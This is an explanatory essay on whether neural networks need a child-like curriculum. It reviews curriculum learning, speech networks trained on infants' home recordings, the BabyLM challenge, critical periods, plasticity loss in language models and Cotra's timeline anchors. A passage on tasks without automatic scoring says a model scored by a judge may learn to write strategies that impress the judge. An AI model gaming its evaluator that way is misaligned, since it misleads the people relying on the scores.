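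Software can also produce tasks at any chosen level of difficulty. Reasoning Gym does this for reasoning problems, and its developers found that models learned faster when trained from easy to hard. In *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) have software choose the problems during training, because orders designed by hand rely on guesswork, and testing every problem can take too much computation. Their method treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit*, the mathematical version of deciding which slot machine to play, and favours problems on which the model is making progress. The choice is similar to Gopnik's between a reliable restaurant and a new one.

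A worked solution can turn even a single hard problem into a series of easier ones. Huang and colleagues mention two 2026 methods that give the model the beginning of a solution and let it finish. The model in the opening example succeeds half of the time when given the first nine of the ten steps, and a quarter of the time when given the first eight. As the model improves, the software can supply fewer steps until the model solves the whole problem.

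A model that sets its own tasks needs a reliable way to check the results. In chess, the rules determine who won. But if a model writes its own mathematics questions and accepts its most common answer as correct, it will reward any mistake it makes consistently. A model can also win an argument against a copy of itself while defending a false claim.

### Where do the first successes come from?

Pretraining makes the search for a correct answer far easier. A model that chose at random among 100,000 possible tokens would produce a particular ten-token answer once in 10^50 attempts, on average. As Mordig and colleagues' tests showed, a pretrained model can already write sensible sentences and often do the individual steps, which gives reinforcement learning something to improve.

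When pretraining doesn't cover a skill well enough, developers can buy demonstrations of it. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, reinforcement learning requires a model to already have some chance of producing the right solution, which is why companies need so much work from human experts. A demonstration also gives feedback on every step. Huang and colleagues proved that supervised fine-tuning can teach their model tasks too long for it to learn from final results alone.

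In experiments by Mordig and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate demonstrations, sometimes made them worse at problems harder than those they had trained on. Reinforcement learning usually improved them, as long as they had some ability to start with. Using a few demonstrations to produce the first successes and then switching to reinforcement learning could combine the strengths of both.

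So a network that rarely succeeds needs easier tasks or some other form of help, but it doesn't need a fixed sequence of lessons, let alone one that takes twenty years. A broad mixture of tasks can be enough, and software can adjust it during training. The experiments on task selection suggest that a poor order may mean training takes a few times as much compute. Those experiments mostly trained small models on mathematics, though, and the developers of leading models rarely publish details of their curricula.

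Graded practice is harder to arrange when a task has no useful easier version. Practising on a combination lock with one digit doesn't help anyone open a lock with four. A scientific problem may require an idea that nobody has had, so there is no demonstration, and nobody knows which simpler problems would lead to it. An easier task can also look relevant without helping, as when training on small stars produced the wrong habits.

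Other tasks can be split into parts, but no program can reliably score the whole. A model might practise parts of a company's strategy, such as forecasting sales and comparing suppliers, without any automatic way to tell whether the full strategy is wise. A human expert or another model can score it instead, but the model being trained may then learn to write strategies that impress the judge. Waiting for the real outcome would avoid this, but it could take years. If only one strategy in a thousand succeeds, the company would also need to try about a thousand to expect one success.

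## What happens when a network is given a child's experience in the child's order?

A child's experience comes in chronological order, with easy and hard material mixed together. A baby can hear nursery rhymes and an argument about money on the same afternoon. For a long time, researchers couldn't test how a network would handle such a sequence, because hardly any recordings covered more than a few dozen hours of one child's life.

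### Recording a thousand days

For *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) put cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes to record the lives of 17 infants. The devices ran for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days per home, and collected about 1.18 million hours of video and sound. Families could have any recording deleted, but they asked for only 297 hours to be deleted. The recordings showed that each household has its own stable vocabulary, which short samples fail to capture.

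In a second paper, *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network for each of eight children. Each network started from random weights and learned only from 1,900 to 6,600 hours of speech from one child's surroundings, or roughly 6 to 27 million words. They posted the study as a preprint in March 2026. It has since appeared in *Science*, according to a news report by Кузнецова–Фантони (2026), *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*.

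### From sound to words

A language model gets its text already cut into tokens. These networks got a continuous stream of sound and had to find the units themselves, using three parts:

- The *encoder* gives every 20 milliseconds of sound one of 512 labels. Training hides 80% of the input, and the encoder has to work out the labels of the hidden parts from the rest. Nobody tells it what the labels should stand for.
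- The *decoder* reads the labels and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next token. If it has heard "banana" often enough, it can predict the end of the word from the beginning.
- The *dictionary* stores sequences that the decoder has learned to predict. A word goes on the list of learned words once the decoder has predicted at least 90% of its length with confidence on 15 occasions.

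The researchers tested each network at the end of every simulated week, on speech from the following week.

Their main example is a child they call Coral. By a simulated age of about 15 months, Coral's network could tell apart 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English. The exception was the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare in the recordings. By 24 months the network had learned thousands of words. Coral's caregivers also filled in a monthly checklist, which the researchers cut to 649 single words. The network learned these words at nearly the same pace as Coral. The other seven networks produced similar results.

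Training a network on 30 months of a child's life typically took 42 hours on one chip, about 500 times faster than the child lived through them. So a network can learn from a child's experience strictly in order without training for years.

### Why hearing everything once didn't work

Training on one day after another causes *catastrophic forgetting*, in which the weight changes from learning something new ruin what the network learned before. Shuffled training avoids this problem. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. Their network learned sums that involved adding one, then lost them while learning to add two.

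A network with three weights can show why. It gives each animal a score, where +1 means "purrs" and −1 means "barks". The score is *s* + *c* for a cat and *s* + *d* for a dog, so *s* affects both. All three weights start at 0.

1. Training on cats raises *s* and *c* equally until both are 0.5. The cat's score is now 1, which is correct.
2. Training on dogs alone has to bring *s* + *d* down from 0.5 to −1. It lowers both weights by 0.75, so *s* becomes −0.25 and *d* becomes −0.75.
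3. The cat's score is now −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25, though no example has ever suggested that cats don't purr.

Replay prevents this. If the network keeps training on cats while it learns about dogs, each cat example reverses the damage the dog examples do to the cat's score. With small steps, the weights settle at *s* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = −1, and both scores are right. Three weights were always enough to store both facts, but the network had to train on the two animals together to find the right values.

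Ordinary training shuffles the data, so every batch mixes cats and dogs. Raviv and colleagues wanted to keep the child's order, so they added replay at the end of each simulated day. The network went through that day's speech once, then went repeatedly through an equally large sample of speech from earlier days, weighted toward recent ones. The researchers compare this to sleep, when patterns of brain activity from the day recur.

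Without replay, Coral's network learned very few words, even though it received about 10 million words a year. It still did poorly with up to five exposures a day, including the first. About 25 to 30 were enough, and more added little.

A network trained 25 times on each day's eight hours of speech processes 200 hours of sound per simulated day. To match this, a toddler who sleeps for 12 hours would have to replay the other 192 hours during sleep at 16 times normal speed.

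The experiment also doesn't prove that forgetting was the problem. More replay means more gradient steps, and a network that has taken too few steps will do badly whether or not it forgets. The researchers chose the batch size so that each network would take about 100,000 steps by the age at which its child understood 50 words. If they left the batch size unchanged when they cut the number of exposures from 25 to one, the network would have taken 4,000 steps by that age, fewer than the 16,000 its encoder's learning rate takes to warm up to its full value. Raviv and colleagues also found that more frequent updates sped up learning, which suggests that the number of steps mattered.

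Repeating each day's speech 25 times and never going back to earlier days could have separated the two explanations. The main text of the preprint reports no such run, nor one on shuffled speech.

The same caution applies to their experiments with less speech. When Coral's network got a tenth of each day's speech, it learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With 30% it learned 80 words, and with 70% about nine-tenths as many as with all of it. The loss was greatest for rare words. With half of each day's speech, the network learned only about 19% of the full vocabulary beyond the checklist. Children probably need to hear rare words several times, but if the batch size was fixed here too, less speech also meant fewer training steps.

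### How much of the match with real children was built in?

The networks' word-learning curves were off by 22 days on average, which sounds impressive. But Raviv and colleagues fitted three settings to each child:

| Setting | How they chose it |
|---|---|
| Batch size | So that the network had taken about 100,000 steps when the child understood 50 words |
| Daily exposures | Whichever of 25, 30, 35 and 40 gave the best match with the child |
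| When the decoder begins to learn at full speed | Around the age at which the child knew half of the checklist words |

The researchers' clearest evidence that the networks capture differences between children is that they closely matched the age at which each child knew half of the words, which ranged from about 12 to 22 months. However, the researchers had used the same ages to set the decoder's timing. The networks matched the speed of learning around that age less well, because they tended to start late and then catch up. Three of the children had only 14 to 20 months of data, so the rest of their networks' curves are extrapolated. The children's own curves are extrapolated after 16 months, when caregivers stopped reporting which words their child understood.

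The researchers also set the stages of learning by holding the decoder back until the encoder had settled, because children plausibly have to learn speech sounds before words. The experiment can't confirm this, since the order was built into the design. The researchers also increased daily speech from two hours to eight over the first 14 months, to imitate the longer waking hours of older babies.

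The speech used for training was much cleaner than what a child hears. Software transcribed the recordings, and other software read the transcripts aloud in eight female voices, one of them matched to the child's mother. This removed background noise, overlapping speech and the exaggerated tone that adults use with babies. Commercial-scale speech software is trained on far more speech than any child hears, and here it did some of the hardest speech processing before the networks' training began.

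Learning a word also means less for the network than for the child. A child who understands "spoon" can look for one, while the network can only predict how the word sounds. And once the network has predicted a word correctly 15 times, the word stays on the list of learned words, even if the network later forgets it.

The basic result holds despite these objections. Eight networks that started from random weights found nearly all the sounds of English and thousands of word forms in as much speech as one child hears. For this early part of language, a network doesn't need tens of thousands of times more fresh data than a person.

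### A hundred million words and no more

The BabyLM Challenge tests the same idea with text and examines grammar more closely. Since 2023, it has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. A child has heard roughly 100 million words by about age ten.

Warstadt and colleagues (2023) describe over 30 entries in the first round. The tests covered grammar, for example by having the model pick the correct one of two nearly identical sentences, and how well the model could adapt to tasks that require understanding a sentence. The winning model beat some models trained on trillions of words. It had an improved network structure and was trained to fill in missing words, going through the text hundreds of times. However, these tests measure knowledge of grammar, and a model can do well on them without being able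 to hold a conversation.

Curricula were one of the most popular ideas in that first round, but most failed. Teams sorted the text by measures such as sentence length or word rarity, or enlarged the vocabulary in stages. A few got modest improvements. As with photographs, a network that trains for long enough on shuffled data probably catches up with one that started on easier data.

The second round of the contest, in 2024, added a category for models that learn from text and pictures together, but no entry in that category beat the organisers' own baseline models. The organisers also found that entries using more computation generally scored higher. This is a problem for a contest about learning like a child, since a child can't go through the same text hundreds of times. In 2025 the organisers limited training to ten passes through the data.

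Raviv and colleagues also object to the assumption that the learner receives language already cut into written units. A baby has to discover where words begin and end. The BabyLM text also wasn't mainly speech to children, especially in the first round, when most of it came from sources such as film subtitles, books and simplified encyclopedia articles. So BabyLM shows how much grammar a network can learn from as many words as a child hears, but it is a poor imitation of a child's experience.

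### Does it help to hear speech for babies first?

Adults speak to babies in short, repetitive sentences and gradually make them longer. If this were a useful curriculum, a network should learn better when it is trained on speech to one-year-olds before speech to five-year-olds.

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024), Stanford researchers Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank trained two kinds of language model on 29 million words of speech to children, and also on artificial conversations written for children of different ages. Ordering the material by the child's age made little difference. The order of lines within a conversation did affect the results, as one would expect, because a reply makes more sense after its question.

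The researchers also found that speech addressed to children wasn't especially good training text. Models learned at least as much from a mixture that included books and subtitles. The researchers concluded that children learn well from little data because of how they learn, rather than because their input is better.

That conclusion covers only the words. When an adult says "look, a doggie", the words are simple, but the child also sees a pointing finger and a dog, neither of which is in the transcript.

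### One child's eyes

MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids learn language* (2024) describes an early attempt to train a network on what a child saw as well as the words he heard. Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of video from a camera worn on the head by Sam, an Australian boy, on and off between the ages of six months and just over two years. The video covers about 1% of his waking hours. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 things people said at the time.

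The network learned to place a picture and a phrase close together if they had occurred at the same moment, and further apart if they hadn't. Many pairs were useless, because parents often talk about things the child isn't looking at. But the word "ball" occurred when a ball was in view more often than it would have by chance, and the network learned the association over many examples.

Vong and colleagues reported in *Science* that the network chose which of four pictures matched a word correctly 62% of the time on Sam's own footage and about 35% of the time on new pictures. Guessing would give 25%. So the network learned something about the balls and cribs in Sam's house, but only a little of it carried over to others. Lake told *Scientific American* that today's models don't need as much input as they get to make meaningful generalisations. This is true of matching simple nouns to objects,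 which is a small part of what Sam could do by the age of two.

More footage hasn't solved the problem so far. Researchers from Meta, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and the École Normale Supérieure created the 2026 EgoBabyVLM Challenge for models that combine images and text. It offers about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by babies and young children. According to DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil*, such models did worse than expected on this footage compared with the tidy collections of captioned pictures developers normally use. A thousand hours is only about three months of a baby's waking life, so this doesn't show that a full childhood of video would fail.

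It does suggest that today's methods depend on tidy data. Someone writing a caption has already decided what matters in the picture and named it, while a baby gets shaky views of a table leg as a parent talks about lunch. DonanımHaber also reports that Frank's team tried a different kind of model on a baby's footage, and that it was better at learning about causes and how scenes change over time. If that result holds up, the improvement came from the learning method, since the child's experience stayed the same.

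### Does a baby's poor eyesight help?

Vision changes much more in the first year than speech does. A newborn sees at most about a twentieth of the detail that an adult with good eyesight does, and sees little contrast and only weak colours. Young babies can't move around, so they spend a lot of time looking at a few familiar faces and objects, often from close up. Once they crawl and walk, they see more things and the view changes faster. Development therefore puts easier visual experience first without anyone having to design the order.

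*Curriculum Learning With Infant Egocentric Videos* (Sheybani et al., 2023) tested whether a network benefits from seeing a child's experience in the child's order. The researchers sorted head-camera video by the infants' age and trained networks on it without labels, for instance by hiding parts of the video and having the network fill them in. Networks that started with the youngest infants' video did best on later tests. The researchers traced the advantage to that video being slow and simple. When a mug stays in view for a minute, the network can learn which of its features stay constant as the light and angle change slightly.

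This is the best evidence that a child's order of experience can help a network, but it covers only the first year. The benefit came from slow, simple video, which a developer could also make without recording from an infant.

Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a Human Developmental Visual Diet Yields Robust, Shape-Based AI Vision*, simulated how children's eyesight develops, but not the scenes children see. They used decades of eyesight measurements to work out how sharpness, contrast and colour vision develop from birth to adulthood. They then degraded ordinary training photographs to match, so that the network began with a newborn's view and ended with an adult's. Networks trained this way relied far more on shape than standard networks, which often rely on texture and may mistake a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant. They also coped better with distorted pictures and with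 small changes designed to fool them, and outperformed much larger models trained on far more data.

The order may not explain this, because the networks also saw many blurred and faded pictures that standard networks never see. In 2021, Hojin Jang and Frank Tong trained networks on pictures that went from blurry to clear. Networks trained on faces could still recognise blurry faces afterwards. Networks trained on objects lost the ability to recognise blurry objects as the pictures became sharper, which looks like ordinary forgetting. In 2024, Jang and Tong instead mixed blurry and clear pictures throughout training, with no developmental order. These networks became more sensitive to shape and coped better with several kinds of visual noise.

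So at least part of the benefit of a baby's eyesight comes from having blurry pictures in the training data. Lu and colleagues got larger gains than earlier methods did. Their gradual schedule may partly explain this, or imitating contrast and colour may have worked better than plain blur.

### Order, content or replay?

Order plausibly explains some of the gains in vision, where starting with slow and simple video helped. There is almost no reason to credit it with gains in language, since putting speech to children in age order made little difference and most of the BabyLM curricula didn't help.

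The content of a child's experience matters more than the order in which a network receives it. Conversations with their lines in the right order, blurry pictures among the sharp ones, and enough speech to include rare words each helped a network learn something it otherwise would not have. A developer can include any of these even when the training examples are shuffled. Pointing and shared attention, which are missing from the data, might matter most, but nobody has yet recorded them in a form that networks learn from well.

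Replay made the biggest difference in the First 1,000 Days study, but the child's order may have created part of the need for it. A network trained on January's recordings before February's risks forgetting January's. People can't avoid this risk because they live their days in sequence, but a developer with a finished set of recordings can avoid it by shuffling them. Replay becomes useful to a machine when new experience keeps arriving after training, as it would for a system that learns on the job for years.

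Two more sets of runs would show how much the order matters in that study. One would repeat each day's speech 25 times without returning to earlier days, and the other would shuffle all the speech and go through it 25 times. Each would take about as many gradient steps as the original method. For eight children at 42 hours per run, both sets together would take at most 672 hours of training, or four weeks on one chip.

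## Do networks have critical periods, after which some things can no longer be learned?

In 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel reported that a kitten raised with one eye closed could barely see with that eye once it was opened. Normal experience afterward didn't repair the damage. Closing an adult cat's eye does no such harm. Biologists use the term *critical period* for an early window in which missing or degraded input does lasting damage. Children have one too, so an untreated cataract can permanently weaken a child's sight.

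The usual explanation for critical periods is that chemical changes in the ageing brain make its connections harder to alter. But *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) describes two findings that suggest competition between the eyes also matters. Closing one eye does more harm than closing both. And when R. W. Guillery damaged a small part of the open eye in 1972, the closed eye later learned to see only in the matching area. The open eye seems to take over brain cells that the two eyes would normally share.

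Networks have no brain chemistry, so if they also have critical periods, the cause must lie in learning itself.

### Blurred pictures first, sharp pictures later

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated a cataract in a network that was learning to recognise objects in small photographs (32 by 32 pixels). For the first part of training, they shrank each photograph to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail. They then trained the network on sharp photographs for another 160 passes through the data, regardless of how long the blurred phase had lasted.

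Networks that got sharp pictures early recovered. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the final network made many more mistakes, up to three times as many. In another test, the blur always lasted 40 passes but started at different times. It did the most harm at around pass 30, when the network was learning fastest, and little or none if it came late.

Networks soon recovered from some early problems, such as upside-down pictures or swapped category names. Replacing the pictures with random noise did some damage, but less than blur. Achille and colleagues argue that this is because a network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blur that pictures have no fine detail. After a long period of blur, the network's first layer still responded only to smooth patterns. Upside-down pictures contain the same edges and textures as normal ones, so most of what the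 network learns from them remains useful.

The effect also appeared in other types of network and with handwritten digits, and it was stronger in networks with more layers. Lu and colleagues' networks benefited from starting with blurry pictures, like those a baby sees, but the pictures sharpened gradually.

### What Fisher information measures

To find out what was changing inside the network, Achille and colleagues used *Fisher information*, which measures how much a small change in the weights would alter the network's predictions. They added it up over all the weights:

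F = average of |gradient of log p(answer)|²

The average is over the training pictures, with answers drawn at random from the network's own predictions.

A tiny example shows how this number can rise and then fall. Take the network that guesses "sat" or "ran", but replace its weight *w* with the product of two weights, *u* × *v*, as if it had two layers. Its Fisher information is p(1 − p)(u² + v²). If the next word is always "sat", training keeps raising both weights:

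| u and v | Probability of "sat" | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 0.002 |

At first, each of the two weights has little effect because the other is so small. Later, the network's confidence is so high that small changes to either weight hardly affect its output.

In the image networks, Fisher information rose sharply during fast early learning and fell as accuracy levelled off. It peaked around the time blur did the most harm. Networks trained on sharp pictures relied mainly on their middle layers, while those trained on blurred ones relied on the upper layers. If the blur ended early, the network could still shift back towards the middle layers, but after long training on blurred pictures it couldn't.

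Achille and colleagues conclude that the network loses its ability to reorganise once Fisher information falls. The timing is consistent with this, but low Fisher information doesn't show that a network can no longer reorganise. In the tiny example, a network that gives "sat" a probability of 98% would still get a large gradient the first time the correct word was "ran", because the gradient depends on how wrong the prediction was.

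### Two channels competing for the same job

Kleinman and colleagues looked for the simplest network that has a critical period. They used *deep linear networks*, whose layers only multiply and add, so they could work out the course of learning with equations. Their first network had two separate channels, like two eyes, whose outputs were added together. When they blocked one channel early in training, the other learned everything. Blocking it midway affected only what the network hadn't learned yet, and blocking it late had almost no effect.

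Suppose that the two channels carry the same signal and that their contributions, *A* and *B*, should add up to 1. If each channel has two layers with equal weights, *A* grows at the rate

2 × A × (1 − A − B),

and *B* grows at the same rate with *B* in place of the first *A*. The expression in brackets is the remaining error. A channel that is already strong therefore grows faster, and both stop when no error is left.

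Let both channels start at 0.01, and block the second until the first reaches 0.1. With one layer per channel, growth depends only on the remaining error, so the second channel nearly catches up. With more layers, the early lead matters much more:

| Layers in each channel | First channel's final share | Second channel's final share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 2 | 91% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 2% |

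The second channel can still learn, but it has almost no error left to correct. If we switched off the first channel, the error would return and the second channel would grow. Doctors cover a child's stronger eye for the same reason, to make the weaker one work. Kleinman and colleagues reproduced Guillery's result by making the open channel unable to learn one feature. The previously blocked channel then learned only that feature.

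The total output in this example is correct either way, so competition alone doesn't explain why blur made networks less accurate. To study that loss of accuracy, Kleinman and colleagues gave networks some of the numbers in a 100 by 100 table and had them work out the rest. The correct table followed a simple pattern, but the networks first trained on a table with a more complicated pattern. Long early training on the complicated table made the final answers worse in networks with two or three layers, but not in those with one. Starting with a simpler table didn't make the final answers worse.

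The damage also depended on how much data the network got. With 2,000 of the 10,000 numbers, many different tables fitted the data, and the network kept some of the complicated pattern it had learned earlier. With 3,000 or 4,000 numbers, the early training did no harm.

### Was the learning rate too low to recover?

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment and saw the same kind of damage, but avoided most of it by resetting the learning rate to its original value when the blur ended. The learning rate in these experiments falls by 3% after every pass, so a network that has seen blurred pictures for 100 passes starts on the sharp ones with about 5% of the original rate, while a network that never sees blur starts on them at the full rate. With the reset, the two networks ended up almost equally accurate.

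Achille and colleagues argued against this explanation because they also found a critical period with a constant learning rate. But that rate was only a fiftieth of their usual starting rate, so training could never take large steps. I think Pawlak's result shows that most of the damage came from the training schedule rather than a permanent loss of the ability to learn.

Raising the learning rate doesn't fully repair the damage. When Pawlak corrupted the pictures in only some categories, the networks kept confusing those categories with others, and resetting the rate helped less. Overall accuracy stayed high, so a developer could easily miss the problem. A higher learning rate also changes more of what the network has already learned.

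### Warm starts, early experience and lost plasticity

In 2020, Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams found a related problem with *warm starting*, which means continuing to train an existing network when new data arrive instead of starting again. Their warm-started networks fitted the training data but did worse on new examples than networks trained from scratch on all the data. They remedied this by multiplying every weight by a number below 1 and adding a little random noise, which keeps part of what the network has learned and makes the network easier to change.

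Pawlak got a similar loss by training a network on only 1,000 of the 50,000 pictures before giving it the rest. This was more harmful than blur, but resetting the learning rate removed the damage completely.

In reinforcement learning, early experience can also affect the data a network gets later, because a network that acts badly keeps collecting poor examples. In 2022, Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues found that agents can overfit their earliest experience and then fail to learn from what follows. A fresh network could learn from the experience a failing agent had collected, so the data weren't the main problem. So they periodically reset part of the agent's network but kept its stored experience. Performance dropped after each reset, then recovered and often ended up higher.

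The most serious version of this problem is a general loss of *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things. This is separate from catastrophic forgetting. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of image tasks in a row, each of which required telling two kinds of object apart. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, although the later tasks were no harder.

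"Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning" (*Nature*, 2024) reports that *continual backpropagation* kept networks plastic by regularly giving a few of the least useful units new random weights. Since those units contribute little, resetting them erases little knowledge. So a network can keep learning for a very long time, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Do language models find a second language harder if they start late?

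People usually learn a second language less well if they start after childhood. Adults also rarely forget their first language, even if they move abroad. Young children do forget theirs. For example, people adopted from Korea by French families before the age of ten no longer recognised Korean.

Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether networks show the same pattern. They trained models with about 130 million weights on English and either German or Finnish, using 600 million tokens of each language. Some models trained on both languages from the start, while others made six passes through the German or Finnish text before training on any English.

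Unlike people, the late starters learned English at least as well as the models that had it from the beginning, even when the researchers extended training to 48 passes per language. Also unlike people, the models forgot nearly all of their first language when training on it stopped.

Constantinescu and colleagues produced a human-like pattern by making the models less plastic. After the models had learned their first language, they penalized changes to each weight, more heavily for weights with more Fisher information. The models then kept more of their first language but learned English much less well, and longer training didn't help. Learning one language first therefore doesn't inevitably cause a critical period for language, though this doesn't prove that the human one is inborn.

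Results for speech are similar. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained networks on recordings of adults talking to children, first in Japanese or French and then in English. Networks that started English later generally told English sounds apart as well as those that started earlier, or better. But none matched a network trained only on English. Early training on another language may have done some harm, or the method may have caused the gap, because these networks learned English using labels derived from their first-language training.

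### Does very long pretraining make a model harder to teach?

These language experiments were short compared with the training of commercial models, which might lose plasticity only after much more training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, saved at different points in pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but over 2% worse on several standard tests after both were fine-tuned to follow instructions.

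The versions also differed in their learning rates, so the researchers trained much smaller models from scratch to remove this difference. When they added the same amount of random noise to these models' weights, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning with smaller steps did less damage, but the model sometimes learned less of the new task.

This fragility doesn't fit well with the fall in Fisher information in image networks, where small changes to the weights affect the output less late in training. The models, data and measurements were different, but a fall in Fisher information can't be a general explanation for why networks become harder to teach.

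Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured plasticity more directly. They trained models with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens each time. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded it. At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, probably because the other languages helped. After enough rounds, every model got worse at it. Three of the smaller models showed the same pattern when the languages were mixed, so sudden changes of language weren't the only cause.

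Larger models lasted longer. The researchers estimated that the decline begins after

0.000013 × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where *P* is the number of weights, leaving out those that represent the tokens. For a model with 1 billion weights, they calculate about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion about 9 trillion. With the unrounded exponent of 0.8269, the largest Llama 3.1 model would reach this point after roughly 260 trillion tokens, but Meta trained it on only 15 trillion. Llama 3's 8-billion-weight model, also trained on 15 trillion, would already be past it. These estimates go far beyond the sizes that anyone tested, especially for the largest model.

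The measured effect was also small, and the researchers had to smooth their results to find where the decline began. They compared each model with itself after the first round, not with a new model, so a model in decline could still learn Vietnamese faster than one starting from scratch.

### How well do the remedies work for language models?

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues looked for a cause that developers could fix. In a model with 53 million weights, over 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-weight model, plasticity kept falling even after the number of inactive units stopped rising. Large weights and poorly working attention (the part of the network that selects which earlier tokens to use) didn't explain all the results either. The researchers suggest resetting inactive units or adding noise, but they didn't test either remedy.

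*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that reactivating inactive parts of a network helps it learn. As pretraining went on, OLMo models relied on fewer of the units that store knowledge, and they became worse at learning and keeping new facts. Making the less-used units more active improved both learning and retention, but didn't fully restore the ability of an earlier version of the model.

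A simpler option is stronger weight decay during pretraining. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, tried different strengths on models with up to 4 billion weights. After fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, models pretrained on 20 tokens per weight did best with a weight decay of 1.0, and one pretrained on 140 tokens per weight did best with 0.3, compared with the usual setting of 0.1. Sometimes the model that was worse after pretraining was better after fine-tuning. OLMo-1B was pretrained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, so it isn't clear how much increasing weight decay would help a model trained for that long.

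### When can a developer just start again?

Developers can retrain a network that missed some early input. Because they save copies during training, they may only need to go back to the last copy from before the problem began. If they shuffle the data from the start, the network is unlikely to miss any common kind of input during its first weeks.

The risk is greater when a new kind of input arrives late. If a developer adds sound to a model that has learned from text, and the text is usually enough to predict the answer, the model may learn to ignore the sound, like the second channel in the example above. Hiding the text in some training examples would force the model to use the sound, and would take much less computation than retraining from scratch.

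Restarting can still be expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, repeating the training of the largest Llama 3.1 model would cost about $62 million and take eleven weeks. Developers therefore test their plans on small models first. Those tests should give early warning of lost plasticity, because small models lose it sooner. But the tests could miss damage from bad early data, which was worse in networks with more layers.

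A system that keeps learning for years would face the problem more often. If a million copies of a model each added 100,000 tokens of experience a day to a shared network, the network would receive 260 trillion tokens in about seven years. By the estimate above, even a network the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model would then start to learn less well. The developer could train a replacement on the same experience if someone had saved it.

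## What does this imply for when general AI could arrive?

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) used the length of a human upbringing to help forecast when developers could afford to train a very powerful AI system. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, warned that many of the report's numbers weren't settled.

She was forecasting *transformative AI*, meaning AI that makes the world economy double every two and a half years instead of every 25. She told Daniel Filan, in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that her reference point was a "virtual human" who could do remote work about as well and as cheaply as a person. That is close to general AI, though she thought a somewhat less capable system might be enough to speed up growth that much.

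### A human lifetime as a budget

Cotra estimated how many operations it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, then when somebody could pay for the training. Nobody had trained one, so she based the first estimate on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

Her lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 operations that a brain may perform in its first 30 years. She multiplied this by a factor centred on 1,000, because computers might learn much less efficiently than brains. That gives 10^27. She then ruled out some of the lowest estimates, which raised the median to about 10^28, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report. The other anchors are far higher:

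| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human upbringing, with the inefficiency factor | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network; each example covers 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network; each example covers 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
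| Long horizon | A brain-sized network; each example covers 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nerve cells since the first ones | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

The *horizon* is how much experience the network must go through before it can tell whether a change to its weights was an improvement. When a network predicts the next word, it finds out immediately. When it runs a project, it may find out only at the end. The cost of training is roughly

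operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples,

so examples that last a thousand times longer make training a thousand times more expensive. A million seconds is about 12 days, and a billion is 32 years. At the far end of the long-horizon anchor, every single example is as long as a human upbringing, and the network needs an enormous number of them. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast.

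These are amounts of computation rather than calendar time, because a network could work through many 12-day examples at once. Overall, Cotra estimated an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### Why did the lifetime anchor get only 5%?

Cotra gave two main reasons. First, a budget that small would probably require a network much smaller than the brain, trained on examples only a few seconds long. She doubted that engineers had beaten evolution at designing efficient learners, and she expected the important skills to have long horizons. Second, if a lifetime's computation were enough, somebody should have succeeded already. Training AlphaStar had taken 10^23 operations in 2019, and several companies could have afforded a run many times larger.

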